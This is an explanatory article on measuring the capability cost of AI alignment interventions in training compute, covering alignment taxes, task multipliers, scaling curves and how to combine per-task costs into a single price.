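# Deciding which capabilities count when pricing an alignment intervention

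## What it means to price an alignment intervention in compute

An alignment intervention is a change a developer makes to an AI model's data, training or architecture so that the model will be safer or better aligned with what people want. The change can also weaken some of the model's abilities. Suppose a company worries that its next language model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it deletes hazardous biology from the training text. It trains one model on the reduced text (the treated model) and an otherwise identical one on the full text (the untreated model), then tests both. The treated model fails most questions on hazardous biology, as intended. It is also clearly weaker in medicine and a little weaker on general knowledge, while its coding score is almost unchanged.

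A manager deciding whether to repeat an alignment intervention, or a regulator deciding whether to require it of other companies, would like a single figure for how much it reduces a model's capabilities. One candidate is the extra training compute the treated model would need to match the untreated one, but that amount would differ from test to test.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call any disadvantage of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one an alignment tax, or sometimes a safety tax. In the post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates three kinds: performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (staff time, compute, payments to human raters) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before release). Leike defines performance taxes one capability at a time, so if the aligned model performs worse than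 the unaligned model on capability X, there is a performance tax on X. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety tax" more broadly, to include both the complexity of implementing a technique and any degradation in general capabilities.

The simplest way to measure a performance tax is to subtract. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a general set of evaluations before safety training, minus its score on the same set afterwards. This takes no further training runs and is adequate for a single test. It fails with several tests because a point on one is not worth the same as a point on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask how 10% greater accuracy on a mathematics benchmark compares with 10% greater accuracy on a multiple-choice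 knowledge test, a comparison that can't be made from accuracy figures alone.

Even on a single scale, equal improvements can take different amounts of compute. Developers often track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2, since a model at 10 is close to guessing at random.

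### Scaling curves and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the usual approximation, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model that uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

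A scaling curve plots performance against training compute for models that differ only in size and amount of training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces the idea to Kaplan and colleagues, who in 2020 found predictable power-law relationships between a language model's performance and its size, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues added in 2022, with a model named Chinchilla, that the best use of a compute budget requires model and data to grow together. Reflection AI fits its curves in the form

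L(C) = a·C^b + c

where L is the loss, C the training compute, b a negative exponent that sets how fast the loss falls, and c a floor that no amount of compute will get below. Its engineers train a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters and project the curve to the full-sized one. They report that the recipe scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude of compute and that Beam performed as predicted. That is a company's account of its own model, on its own code and web text, but it shows a developer using such curves to make decisions.

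With a curve, one can express a better training method as an equivalent increase in compute. An early example is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The largest AI experiments used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and Hernandez and Brown estimated that better algorithms had made each operation about 25 times more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in what they call effective compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines the term as the training compute that would match a given performance without the improvement in algorithms, and stresses that the quantity is always relative to a chosen measure of performance. A claim that a model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4 is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure, such as test loss.

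### A recipe for gains

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. For each technique they calculated a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the enhancement, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model that has the enhancement and the same training compute C.
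3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the enhanced model performs as well as a plain model with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the third step. If results exist for plain models at three or more scales, one can fit a scaling curve and use it to convert performance into compute. Otherwise, Davidson and colleagues give only a bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain at more than 20-fold. They ran no experiments and say they have little confidence in any individual estimate.

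### The task multiplier

Nothing in the recipe requires the change to be an improvement. If the treated model is worse, p* lies below p, the untreated model could have reached p* with less compute, and the ratio falls below one. Reflection AI applies exactly this test to every proposed change in its pretraining recipe. From the curve above, it calculates

compute efficiency = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

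where L is the loss that the changed model reached with compute C. A value above one is a gain and a value below one is a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untreated model's loss stands 0.500 above the floor, the treated model's stands 0.505 above it, and b is −0.15. The compute efficiency is then 0.936. A 1% difference in reducible loss has wasted over 6% of the training compute.

The task multiplier is more useful for pricing because it measures how much more compute a company would need. It is the factor by which the company would have to multiply the treated model's training compute for it to match the untreated model on one task. A multiplier of 1.05 means 5% more compute, and a multiplier below one means the treated model is better at the task. The multiplier in the invented example is about 1/0.936, or 1.07.

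Published figures often need converting into a multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the treated model needs to match the untreated one. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia and fitted a separate scaling curve for each of three areas of knowledge. They reported a "compute penalty", which is the percentage by which the untreated model could cut its compute and still match the treated one. A penalty of p corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(1 − p). For general knowledge they give 5% in one place and 6% in another, so the multiplier is 1.05 or 1.06. The conversion hardly matters for small penalties, but a 50% penalty is a multiplier of 2, and a 99% penalty is a multiplier of 100.

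Small multipliers are also hard to distinguish from noise. Reflection AI disregards changes in compute efficiency of less than about 5%, because the random seed and data sampling can cause changes that large on their own. A multiplier of 1.05 from a single pair of models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Shilov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but we can't infer much about the precision of their figure from Reflection AI's threshold.

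One can ask how much less compute would bring the untreated model down to the treated model's level, or how much more would bring the treated model up to the untreated model's. Davidson and colleagues note, for gains, that both definitions are legitimate but give different results whenever the effect changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) handles this by treating the gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier holds only at a stated budget.

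The two directions give nearly the same figure when the compute loss is a few percent, but can give very different figures when it is large. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deleted medical text from training data, then used the loss curve for untreated models to estimate how much compute would have produced the same loss on medical articles. For their largest models, it was less than 1/7,000 of the compute they had used. Strictly, 7,000 is the multiplier for catching up with an untreated model trained with 1/7,000 of that compute. They also found that filtering hurts more as models grow, so if the trend continued, catching up with the full-sized untreated model would take considerably more than 7,000 times the compute.

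The calculation assumes that more compute improves the score, so it can fail on tests where that is not true. When Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning on Aqua, a set of algebra problems, the formula returned 0.05, which would imply a twentyfold loss. They call this estimate meaningless, because it arose from the larger of the two plain models scoring worse than the smaller. The reasoning prompt raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A treated model may also level off below the untreated one however long it trains, and then no finite multiplier exists.

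### Why compute is the unit

Task multipliers are all measured in compute, which has a price, whereas points on different benchmarks share no unit. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. At that price, a multiplier of 1.05 is worth $2.5 million and a multiplier of 1.5 is worth $25 million. Compute also takes time. Reflection AI pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips, so 5% more compute would have occupied the same chips for a little over a day longer, and a multiplier of 2 would have meant nearly another four weeks or twice as many chips. Adding chips does not always save time, because some calculations must wait for others to finish. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists ignoring this constraint among the weaknesses of effective compute, but uses the concept anyway, partly because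 major AI laboratories already use it in their strategic planning.

The performance tax can be measured in the extra compute spent each time someone uses the model, as Leike proposes, rather than in extra training compute. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. This measure suits a question about what customers will pay, since the extra compute is needed for every query. Extra training compute is spent only once, and it suits the question of how far an intervention sets a developer back.

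### From many multipliers to one price

Suppose the company that deleted hazardous biology finds multipliers of 1.02 for coding, 1.05 for general knowledge, 1.60 for medicine and 50 for hazardous biology (all four are invented). The compute price of the intervention is the single figure the company gets by combining them. The basket is the set of tasks it counts, with the weight it gives each. The company has to make three decisions to get from the multipliers to the price.

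The company must decide how to combine the multipliers for the four tasks. Their plain average is 13.4 and the highest is 50. Neither matches a purchase the company would make, because extra training compute improves most skills at once. A budget large enough to restore the model's performance in medicine would make it better at coding than the model without the intervention.

Whoever prices the intervention must decide how much weight to give each task. If we set hazardous biology aside for now, the unweighted average for coding, medicine and general knowledge is 1.22. The average drops to 1.08 if coding gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each.

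Pricing an intervention in compute also requires deciding which capability losses to leave out. An intended loss is one the intervention was designed to cause, and a collateral loss is a side effect. Rathi and Radford separate the two before training by specifying a forget set of capabilities the model should lack and a retain set it should keep. Subject matter alone doesn't determine which losses are intended. Rathi and Radford aimed to remove medicine and protect the neighbouring field of biology, while Shilov and colleagues removed biology and counted medicine among the knowledge worth keeping.

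## Why one intervention has a different compute cost on every task

The company that deleted hazardous biology found multipliers ranging from 1.02 for coding to 50 for hazardous biology. Those numbers were invented, but real techniques' multipliers also vary widely between tasks. One cause is that the model had learned far more about biology than about coding from the deleted text. The other is that extra training compute improves some skills quickly and others slowly, so equal damage to two skills can take very different amounts of compute to repair.

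### What a 1% rise in loss costs

Take a scaling curve without its floor, and write the untreated model's loss on some task as

L = A·C^(−a)

where C is training compute, A sets the height of the curve and a sets how fast loss falls. Suppose the intervention raises the loss on this task by a fraction d at every scale. To find the task multiplier m, give the treated model m times the compute and set its loss equal to the untreated model's:

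(1 + d)·A·(mC)^(−a) = A·C^(−a)

A and C cancel, which leaves

m = (1 + d)^(1/a)

For small rises in loss, the extra compute is roughly d divided by a, so halving the exponent about doubles the bill.

| Exponent a | Fall in loss when compute doubles | Multiplier after a 1% rise in loss | Multiplier after a 5% rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 1.22 | 2.65 |
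| 0.02 | 1.4% | 1.64 | 11.5 |

The same percentage increase in loss takes the most extra compute to offset on tasks where compute helps least. A manager who saw only the multipliers 1.10, 1.22 and 1.64 might conclude that the intervention had hurt the third task most, although the loss rose by 1% on all three.

Exponents for text loss vary with the fitting method. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits two curves to the same training runs. The exponent is 0.044 if the curve has no floor and 0.065 if it has a floor of about 0.99. Either exponent works if the damage is measured on the same basis, as a percentage of total loss for the first and of loss above the floor for the second. Suppose the untreated model's loss is 3.0 and the intervention adds 0.03. Without a floor, that is a 1% rise and the multiplier is 1.25. With the floor, the loss above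 it rises 1.5% from 2.01, and the multiplier is 1.26. Applying the 0.065 exponent to the 1% rise would wrongly give 1.17.

The same paper finds that a single exponent describes the data poorly. Loss falls with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and about 0.032 at large scale. Taken on their own, those exponents imply that offsetting a 1% rise in loss takes 1.09 and 1.36 times as much compute, respectively. A developer who uses an exponent from small models may therefore underestimate the compute needed to offset the same percentage rise on a large one.

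Tasks with different exponents can still have the same multiplier. If an intervention's only effect were equivalent to discarding 10% of the training compute, loss would rise by 1.1% on a task with an exponent of 0.10 and by 0.2% on a task with an exponent of 0.02, but the multiplier would be 1.11 on both. Multipliers differ between tasks when an intervention damages skills in a different pattern than a smaller compute budget would.

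### The spread for a single technique

An early example comes from the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues. It covers models that are now several generations old, so its figures are history, but one of its cases is an alignment intervention. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, using human demonstrations and then human ratings of its answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated what this training was worth on three groups of tests:

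- more than 3,900 times the training compute at following instructions;
- more than 130 times on a few language benchmarks, covering truthfulness and summarisation;
- nothing on many other language benchmarks.

In terms of cost, the task multiplier was below 1/3,900 for following instructions and about 1 on many other tests.

The largest figure, 3,900, is the product of two lower bounds, 30 and 130. Training on demonstrations raised judges' preference for the model's answers more than making the model 30 times larger did, and further training on ratings raised it more than making the model 130 times larger did. The figure of 130 comes from a comparison in which the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues call human preference an overly optimistic measure, because the second stage of training optimised for it.

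Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. Many techniques help in one domain, whereas extra training compute tends to help everywhere. The same warning applies to compute costs. A model with three-eighths less training compute would be worse at coding and general knowledge as well as medicine, so a multiplier of 1.60 in medicine does not mean the treated model is that weak overall.

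They also suspect that researchers choose tests that make their own techniques look good. Someone pricing an alignment intervention might choose tests that make it look better if they want to adopt it, or worse if they don't.

### Gaps that close, persist or widen

A multiplier usually comes from small models, because few developers will train a large model twice to find out what an intervention costs. Whether the figure carries over depends on how skills improve relative to one another as compute grows. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied this with 255 language models, 85 on each of three collections of text, trained with 10^18 to 10^20 operations. They divided the loss on one kind of test material by the loss on a reference kind and fitted the ratio as

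G(C) = γ·C^Δβ

where γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the exponent for the reference material minus the exponent for the other material. If Δβ is negative the gap closes as compute grows, if it is zero the gap persists, and if it is positive the gap widens.

Gaps in loss between academic subjects narrowed as training compute grew. Held and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many fields, and compared other subjects with science and mathematics. For models trained on the CommonPile collection, which is rich in academic and legal text, loss at 10^18 operations was 29% higher in the humanities and 16% higher in the social sciences. By 10^20 operations, both were within 5% of science and mathematics. On a second collection, Nemotron, loss over the same range fell from 2.45 to 1.56 in science and mathematics and from 3.16 to a projected 1.61 in the humanities. A power law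 through each pair of points has an exponent of about 0.10 for science and mathematics and 0.15 for the humanities. Offsetting a 1% rise in loss would therefore take about 11% more compute in science and mathematics and 7% more in the humanities.

The results for regional varieties of English were less consistent. With written American English as the reference, the gap for Canadian English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The gap for Singapore was roughly flat, while those for Nigeria and Sri Lanka widened. On CommonPile, models did slightly worse on text from Singapore than on text from Nigeria until about 6 × 10^19 operations, and better after that. Models improved faster on varieties with more English speakers online, which suggests that the amount of relevant training text affects the exponent. If so, an intervention that deletes text on a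 subject might also slow the model's improvement in that subject as compute grows. Held and colleagues did not test this by deleting text.

They also found that it matters how a developer uses the extra compute. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, the gaps between varieties of English stayed almost constant, whereas making models larger changed them. So two laboratories could find different task multipliers for the same intervention if one trains the treated model for longer and the other makes it bigger.

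None of these models had undergone an alignment intervention, but Held and colleagues also used the ratio to compare training methods, which is closer to comparing a treated model with an untreated one. Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters, had a clear advantage over the standard rule at small scale, but the advantage shrank as compute grew. Two changes meant to stabilize training instead helped more at larger scale. A multiplier measured on small models could likewise overstate or understate the compute cost at full size. Reflection AI's Beam model, for example, used about 33,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study.

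### Two directions of measurement

Many published figures give what we call the cutback instead of the task multiplier. The cutback is the factor by which developers could have reduced the untreated model's compute and still matched the treated model.

Let the untreated model's loss be A·C^(−a) and the treated model's loss be B·C^(−b), and let R be the treated loss divided by the untreated loss at the same compute. To catch up, the treated model has to lower its loss by a factor of R along its own curve, so

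task multiplier = R^(1/b)

To fall to the treated model's level, the untreated model has to raise its loss by a factor of R along its own curve, so

cutback = R^(1/a)

When the treated and untreated exponents are the same, the cutback and the task multiplier are equal. Suppose instead that the untreated exponent is 0.05 and the treated one is 0.04. If the treated loss is 1% higher, the cutback is 1.22 and the task multiplier is 1.28, a difference that would change few decisions. If the loss is 10% higher, they are 6.7 and 10.8. If it is 50% higher, they are about 3,300 and 25,000.

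When the exponents differ, R changes with compute. If the 1% gap in this example appeared at 10^20 operations, the gap at Beam's budget would be 12%, the cutback would be 9.8 and the task multiplier would be 17. Comparing a single pair of small models would not show this change.

The cutback is easier to measure than the task multiplier. A developer who already has a scaling curve for untreated models needs only one treated model to measure the cutback, while the task multiplier requires treated models at several scales and usually a projection beyond the largest. The 7,000-fold figure for token filtering is a cutback.

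Most evidence on how often exponents differ comes from improvements in architecture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern transformer, the standard design for language models, with one that lacked several refinements made since 2017, and found nearly identical exponents. The exponent did differ for the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, which needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports changes to the transformer whose advantage grows with scale, and the best of them reaches an advantage of 1.55 times at 10^20 operations.

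A constant multiplier is a reasonable first guess for a small change in architecture but a poor one for a large change. It is less clear whether it suits changes to training data, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* ran no experiments on data. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text hurts more as models grow, which is a reason to expect unequal exponents, at least on the deleted subject. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also raises the opposite possibility, that some methods do worse than the alternative in small models and better in large ones. An alignment intervention of that kind would appear to require extra compute in every test small enough to run.

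### Floors and ceilings

Benchmark scores add another difficulty because they have a floor and a ceiling. On four-option questions, a model that guesses scores 25%, and the maximum is 100%. Between those limits, accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, so gaining a percentage point takes more compute at some scores than at others.

The crudest conversion ignores the limits and assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. Davidson and colleagues used it for an agent that answers questions requiring several facts. A tenfold increase in compute seemed to add 15 points and the agent gained 39, so they estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much compute. If the slope were 10 points per tenfold increase, the same improvement would be equivalent to nearly 8,000 times as much. They had only two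 data points for the slope and describe the estimate as very uncertain.

On hard tests, where plain models barely improve over the range measured, this conversion can produce very large estimates. Minerva is a model trained further on scientific papers, with its final answer chosen by a vote among its attempts. Its estimated gain was 1,200,000 on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark but only 6 on the school problems of GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and point out that a large figure may only mean that extra compute does little for that test.

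A better curve takes the limits into account. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy on twelve benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy Q so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

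They then fit

−log(Q′) = A/C^α

with separate values of A and α for each benchmark. The negative logarithm now plays the part that loss played earlier, so the task multiplier is the ratio of the two models' logarithms, raised to the power 1/α. The table applies this to a fall of two percentage points on a four-option test, with an invented α of 0.25.

| Untreated model | Treated model | Task multiplier |
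|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 68% | 1.4 |
| 97% | 95% | 8.2 |

On a test of 500 questions, each of these drops in score equals ten questions. The bottom row is also the most sensitive to the assumption that a perfect score is possible. Many benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, so Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their curve with a lower maximum score. If the best attainable score were 98% and α stayed the same, the multiplier in the bottom row would rise from 8.2 to 86.

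Scores near chance are unreliable because they vary more from run to run. Krajewski and colleagues leave out runs less than five points above chance when they fit their curves, which would exclude the 28% in the top row. Even so, their predictions for larger models were off by two percentage points on average, as much as the entire drop that the table converts into compute.

A test can't show the damage from an intervention if the models with and without it both score near the bottom or top of the test's range. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. An intervention that weakened such a model's grasp of code would appear to have no compute cost on a coding test. A loss would also be hidden if both models answered nearly every question correctly.

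The curve can also flatten as models approach a ceiling. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and found a compute exponent of about 0.38 on GSM8K, where they solved nearly every problem, and about 0.58 on the harder MATH. Offsetting a 1% rise in error would take 2.7% more compute on GSM8K and 1.7% more on MATH.

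### Loss on text and success on tasks

The conversion is steadier when the multiplier is measured on text loss alone. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to how transformers encode word position, calculates its multipliers in two ways, by interpolating between untreated models and by fitting a curve to them. The multipliers are around 1.03 to 1.05, and the two methods never differ by more than 0.009.

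But customers pay for success on tasks, which text loss predicts only loosely. Krajewski and colleagues tried predicting accuracy in two stages, first from compute to the loss on correct answers and then from that loss to accuracy. The average error was about three times as large as when they predicted accuracy directly from compute, because errors in the first stage grew in the second. Held and colleagues found that loss on MMLU questions predicts accuracy well, including for other developers' models, but they had to choose the question format carefully. Compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the answer's full text. A laboratory could therefore change its multiplier on MMLU by changing how it scores the exam.

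Even without any scoring problem, text loss and task loss can give different multipliers. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues trained models on six collections of text and code and found that loss on one kind of material predicts loss on another along a smooth curve, which often bends. For models trained on ordinary text, each further improvement brings a smaller gain on code than the last, and a larger gain on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

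If the treated model lies on the same curve of task loss against text loss as the untreated models, both its losses match those of an untreated model with some smaller compute budget. The multiplier is then the same whichever loss one uses, even though the curve bends. The multipliers differ when the intervention moves the model off the curve.

Interventions that change the training data are the most likely to have different compute costs on different tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's losses on different datasets relate to each other. Model size, training settings and even the choice between two very different architectures made little difference. The paper did not study alignment interventions, but its findings imply that changing the architecture should multiply the compute needed by a similar factor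 on every task, at least when measured on loss, while deleting data can multiply it by very different factors.

Deleting data can also raise the floor of the treated model's loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a model trained on one collection may level off at a loss well above what it would reach if trained directly on the test material, even when the two collections seem similar. Suppose that on medical questions the loss floor is 1.00 for the untreated model and 1.10 for the treated one, and that the part above the floor falls identically for both with an exponent of 0.15. When the untreated model's loss is 2.00, the task multiplier is 2.0. It rises to 4.4 when the untreated loss reaches 1.50 and to about 100 at 1.20. At 1.10, no amount of compute will let the treated model catch up. The multiplier on general text could stay close to 1, because so little of that text is about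 medicine.

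## Combining the task costs into one figure

Suppose a company must choose between two alignment interventions, P and Q. It has measured both interventions' task multipliers on knowledge, coding and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out with tools in many dependent steps). P adds little to the compute needed for knowledge and coding but doubles it for agentic work. Q adds 30% to the compute needed for every task. The figures are invented, and for now the three tasks count equally.

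| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Coding | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Agentic work | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Geometric mean | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 1.30 |

P's combined figure is lower than Q's by the median, higher by the arithmetic mean and the maximum, and the same by the geometric mean. All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A manager who picks a rule before asking which of these matters to the company may also be deciding whether P or Q comes out ahead.

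### What each rule prices

If a company trains a separate model for each task, with the same compute for each, the arithmetic mean shows whoever approves the total budget how much more compute an intervention requires. Without an intervention, the company uses three units of compute. With P it uses 1.05 + 1.05 + 2.00 = 4.10 units, or 37% more, and with Q it uses 3.90.

The geometric mean averages doublings of compute. A multiplier of 2.0 is one doubling and a multiplier of 1.05 is 0.07 of a doubling. P's average across the tasks is 0.38 of a doubling, so its geometric mean is 2^0.38, or 1.30. The geometric mean suits a researcher comparing the relative damage from many interventions, because a task that needs twice the compute exactly offsets one that needs half as much.

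The median is the cost on the middle task when tasks are ranked by cost. A laboratory that screens dozens of interventions on noisy tests might use it, since one bad measurement hardly changes it. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect severe damage confined to a few tasks. P's median would still be 1.05 if agentic work needed 2,000 times the compute.

The maximum is right for a customer who needs every task restored. A bank might use the model as an agent to look up regulations, write code to check accounts against them, and run the checks over several hours. If the agent can no longer finish the run, knowing the regulations better doesn't help. The developer has to buy enough compute to restore the worst-affected skill, which under P means doubling it, even though knowledge and coding end up better than before.

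Noise alone raises the maximum as the number of tests grows. If the true multiplier were 1.05 on all of 20 tasks and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, the largest of the 20 results would average about 1.27.

### Why ratios call for a geometric mean

Computer engineers debated the same choice in the 1980s, when they summarised a machine's speed on a set of test programs relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

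Arithmetic means can give contradictory comparisons of P and Q. Each task multiplier is a ratio to the untreated model, but someone choosing between P and Q might compare them directly. If the multipliers do not change with scale, this can be done by dividing one model's multipliers by the other's. The P model then needs 0.81 times as much compute as the Q model on both knowledge and coding, and 1.54 times as much on agentic work. The arithmetic mean of the three ratios is 1.05, so P appears to need 5% more compute than Q. With P as the reference, the Q model needs 1.24 times as much compute on both knowledge and coding, and 0.65 times as much on agentic work. The mean is then 1.04, so Q appears to need 4% more compute than P. The geometric mean is 1.00 in both directions.

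Arithmetic averaging also gives two different figures for P alone, depending on whether a laboratory records multipliers or compute efficiencies (one divided by the multiplier). P's efficiencies are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.80, which implies a multiplier of 1.25, but averaging the multipliers directly gives 1.37. The geometric mean gives a multiplier of 1.30 either way.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent, but "consistently wrong". Smith held that the time a machine needs for a given amount of work is the ultimate measure of its performance, so any summary should be proportional to total time. He used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, a workload of two programs weighted 60% and 40%. Processor X takes 20 units of time on the first and 40 on the second, while processor Y takes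 10 and 80. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, which makes Y look faster even though it takes longer to run that workload.

Smith's remedy is to add up the times before taking the ratio. A company with separate models would add up their compute instead. If its agentic model uses eight units and the other two use one each, P raises the total from 10 units to 18.1, so its price is 1.81. Q's price remains 1.30. The figure of 1.37 for P was correct only because the three budgets were equal.

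Smith is right when someone will actually pay each task's cost, because there is then a true total, which the geometric mean can misstate. When nobody will pay these costs and the multipliers only show relative damage, it matters more that the answer doesn't depend on which model is the reference, and this favours the geometric mean.

### One purchase for every task

A developer who sells one general model buys compute for all its skills together. Any compute it buys to restore agentic performance after P also improves knowledge and coding, and some customers would regard those gains as compensation if agentic performance were only partly restored.

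The compensating rule looks for the one increase in compute that restores the weighted total score. Let S_i(C) be the untreated model's score on task i with compute C, T_i(C) the treated model's score, and w_i the value of one point on that task. The developer needs the number of doublings x for which

Σ w_i·T_i(2^x·C) = Σ w_i·S_i(C)

Now let l_i be the points that the intervention costs on task i, and g_i the points that the treated model gains there each time compute doubles. Over a short stretch the scaling curve is nearly straight, so

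T_i(2^x·C) ≈ S_i(C) − l_i + g_i·x

Substituting this into the first equation removes S_i(C) from both sides and leaves

x = Σ w_i·l_i / Σ w_i·g_i

That is the weighted score loss divided by the weighted score gain per doubling, and the compute price is 2^x.

If two equally valued tasks each lose 3 points, and the model gains 6 points per doubling of compute on the first and 1 on the second, repairing them separately would take half a doubling for the first and three doublings for the second. The average is 1.75 doublings, or 3.4 times the compute. Under the compensating rule, the total loss is 6 points and each doubling recovers 7, so the developer needs 0.86 of a doubling, or 1.8 times the compute. The model then scores 2.1 points higher than before the intervention on the first task and 2.1 points lower on the second.

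The formula also shows how this rule relates to the geometric mean. A task's own cost in doublings is x_i = l_i/g_i, so the points lost are g_i·x_i, and

x = Σ w_i·g_i·x_i / Σ w_i·g_i

When losses are small, the overall compute multiplier that compensates for them is a weighted geometric mean of the task multipliers. Each task's weight is its value times the rate at which performance on it improves with compute, so a task gets less weight if its multiplier is large only because compute does little for it.

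It can break the tie between P and Q in either direction. Suppose a doubling adds 3 points on knowledge and on coding. If it adds 6 points on agentic work, agentic work carries half the weight and P's price is 1.45. If it adds only 1.5 points, agentic work carries a fifth of the weight and P's price is 1.19. Q's price is 1.30 in both cases, because all its multipliers are equal.

The rule requires the developer to decide what a point on one test is worth in points on another, which is the comparison that measuring in compute was supposed to avoid. Doubling the number of points on a test doubles both the loss and the gain per doubling of compute, so the task multiplier stays the same. But the compensating price changes unless the developer also halves the value of a point.

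The short formula is also unreliable for large losses, because scaling curves bend. A developer with fitted curves can solve the original equation numerically, but the equation sometimes has no solution. If the first task in the example had started at 98%, its score could not have finished 2.1 points higher, because it would have exceeded 100%.

### A cost-of-living index for capabilities

The compensating rule closely resembles a cost-of-living index in economics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *An Introductory Look at the Chained Consumer Price Index* defines that index as the lowest spending that would give a household its base-period satisfaction at the new prices, divided by what the household actually spent in the base period. The compensating price is the same ratio, with a developer in place of the household, the weighted total score in place of satisfaction, and compute in place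 of spending.

In both cases the aim is to restore overall satisfaction. The household may end up with a different shopping basket, and the developer with a model that is better at coding and worse at agentic work. One could instead insist on the original basket. The IMF's *An Introduction to CPI Methodology* calls the cost-of-living index and the pure price index "two very different concepts" and says statisticians must choose between them. A developer who promises that no skill will fall has chosen the equivalent of a fixed basket, so the combined figure is the largest of the task costs.

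In January 1999 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics switched from arithmetic to geometric means for about 61% of the consumer price index. Its *New CPI estimator expected to lower inflation rate by 0.2 percent* (1999) explains that the arithmetic mean tracked the cost of fixed quantities, whereas the geometric mean works better when people buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive. The Bureau expected the change of formula alone to lower measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

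That argument for the geometric mean does not carry over to compute. It assumes that shoppers switch between goods as relative prices change, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates with lettuce. When iceberg becomes more expensive relative to romaine, the formula implies that people buy about 20% less iceberg and 20% more romaine, keeping their relative spending on the two constant. A developer who only adds compute cannot make this kind of substitution, because the training run improves knowledge, coding and agentic work in proportions set by the scaling curves. The geometric mean is still useful for comparing interventions because it is consistent.

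### Gains that cancel losses

Interventions often improve some skills, and the rules differ in how much these gains offset losses on other tasks. If one task has a multiplier of 2.0 and another has a multiplier of 0.5, the geometric mean is 1.00, so the intervention appears to cause no overall loss. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 and the maximum is 2.0.

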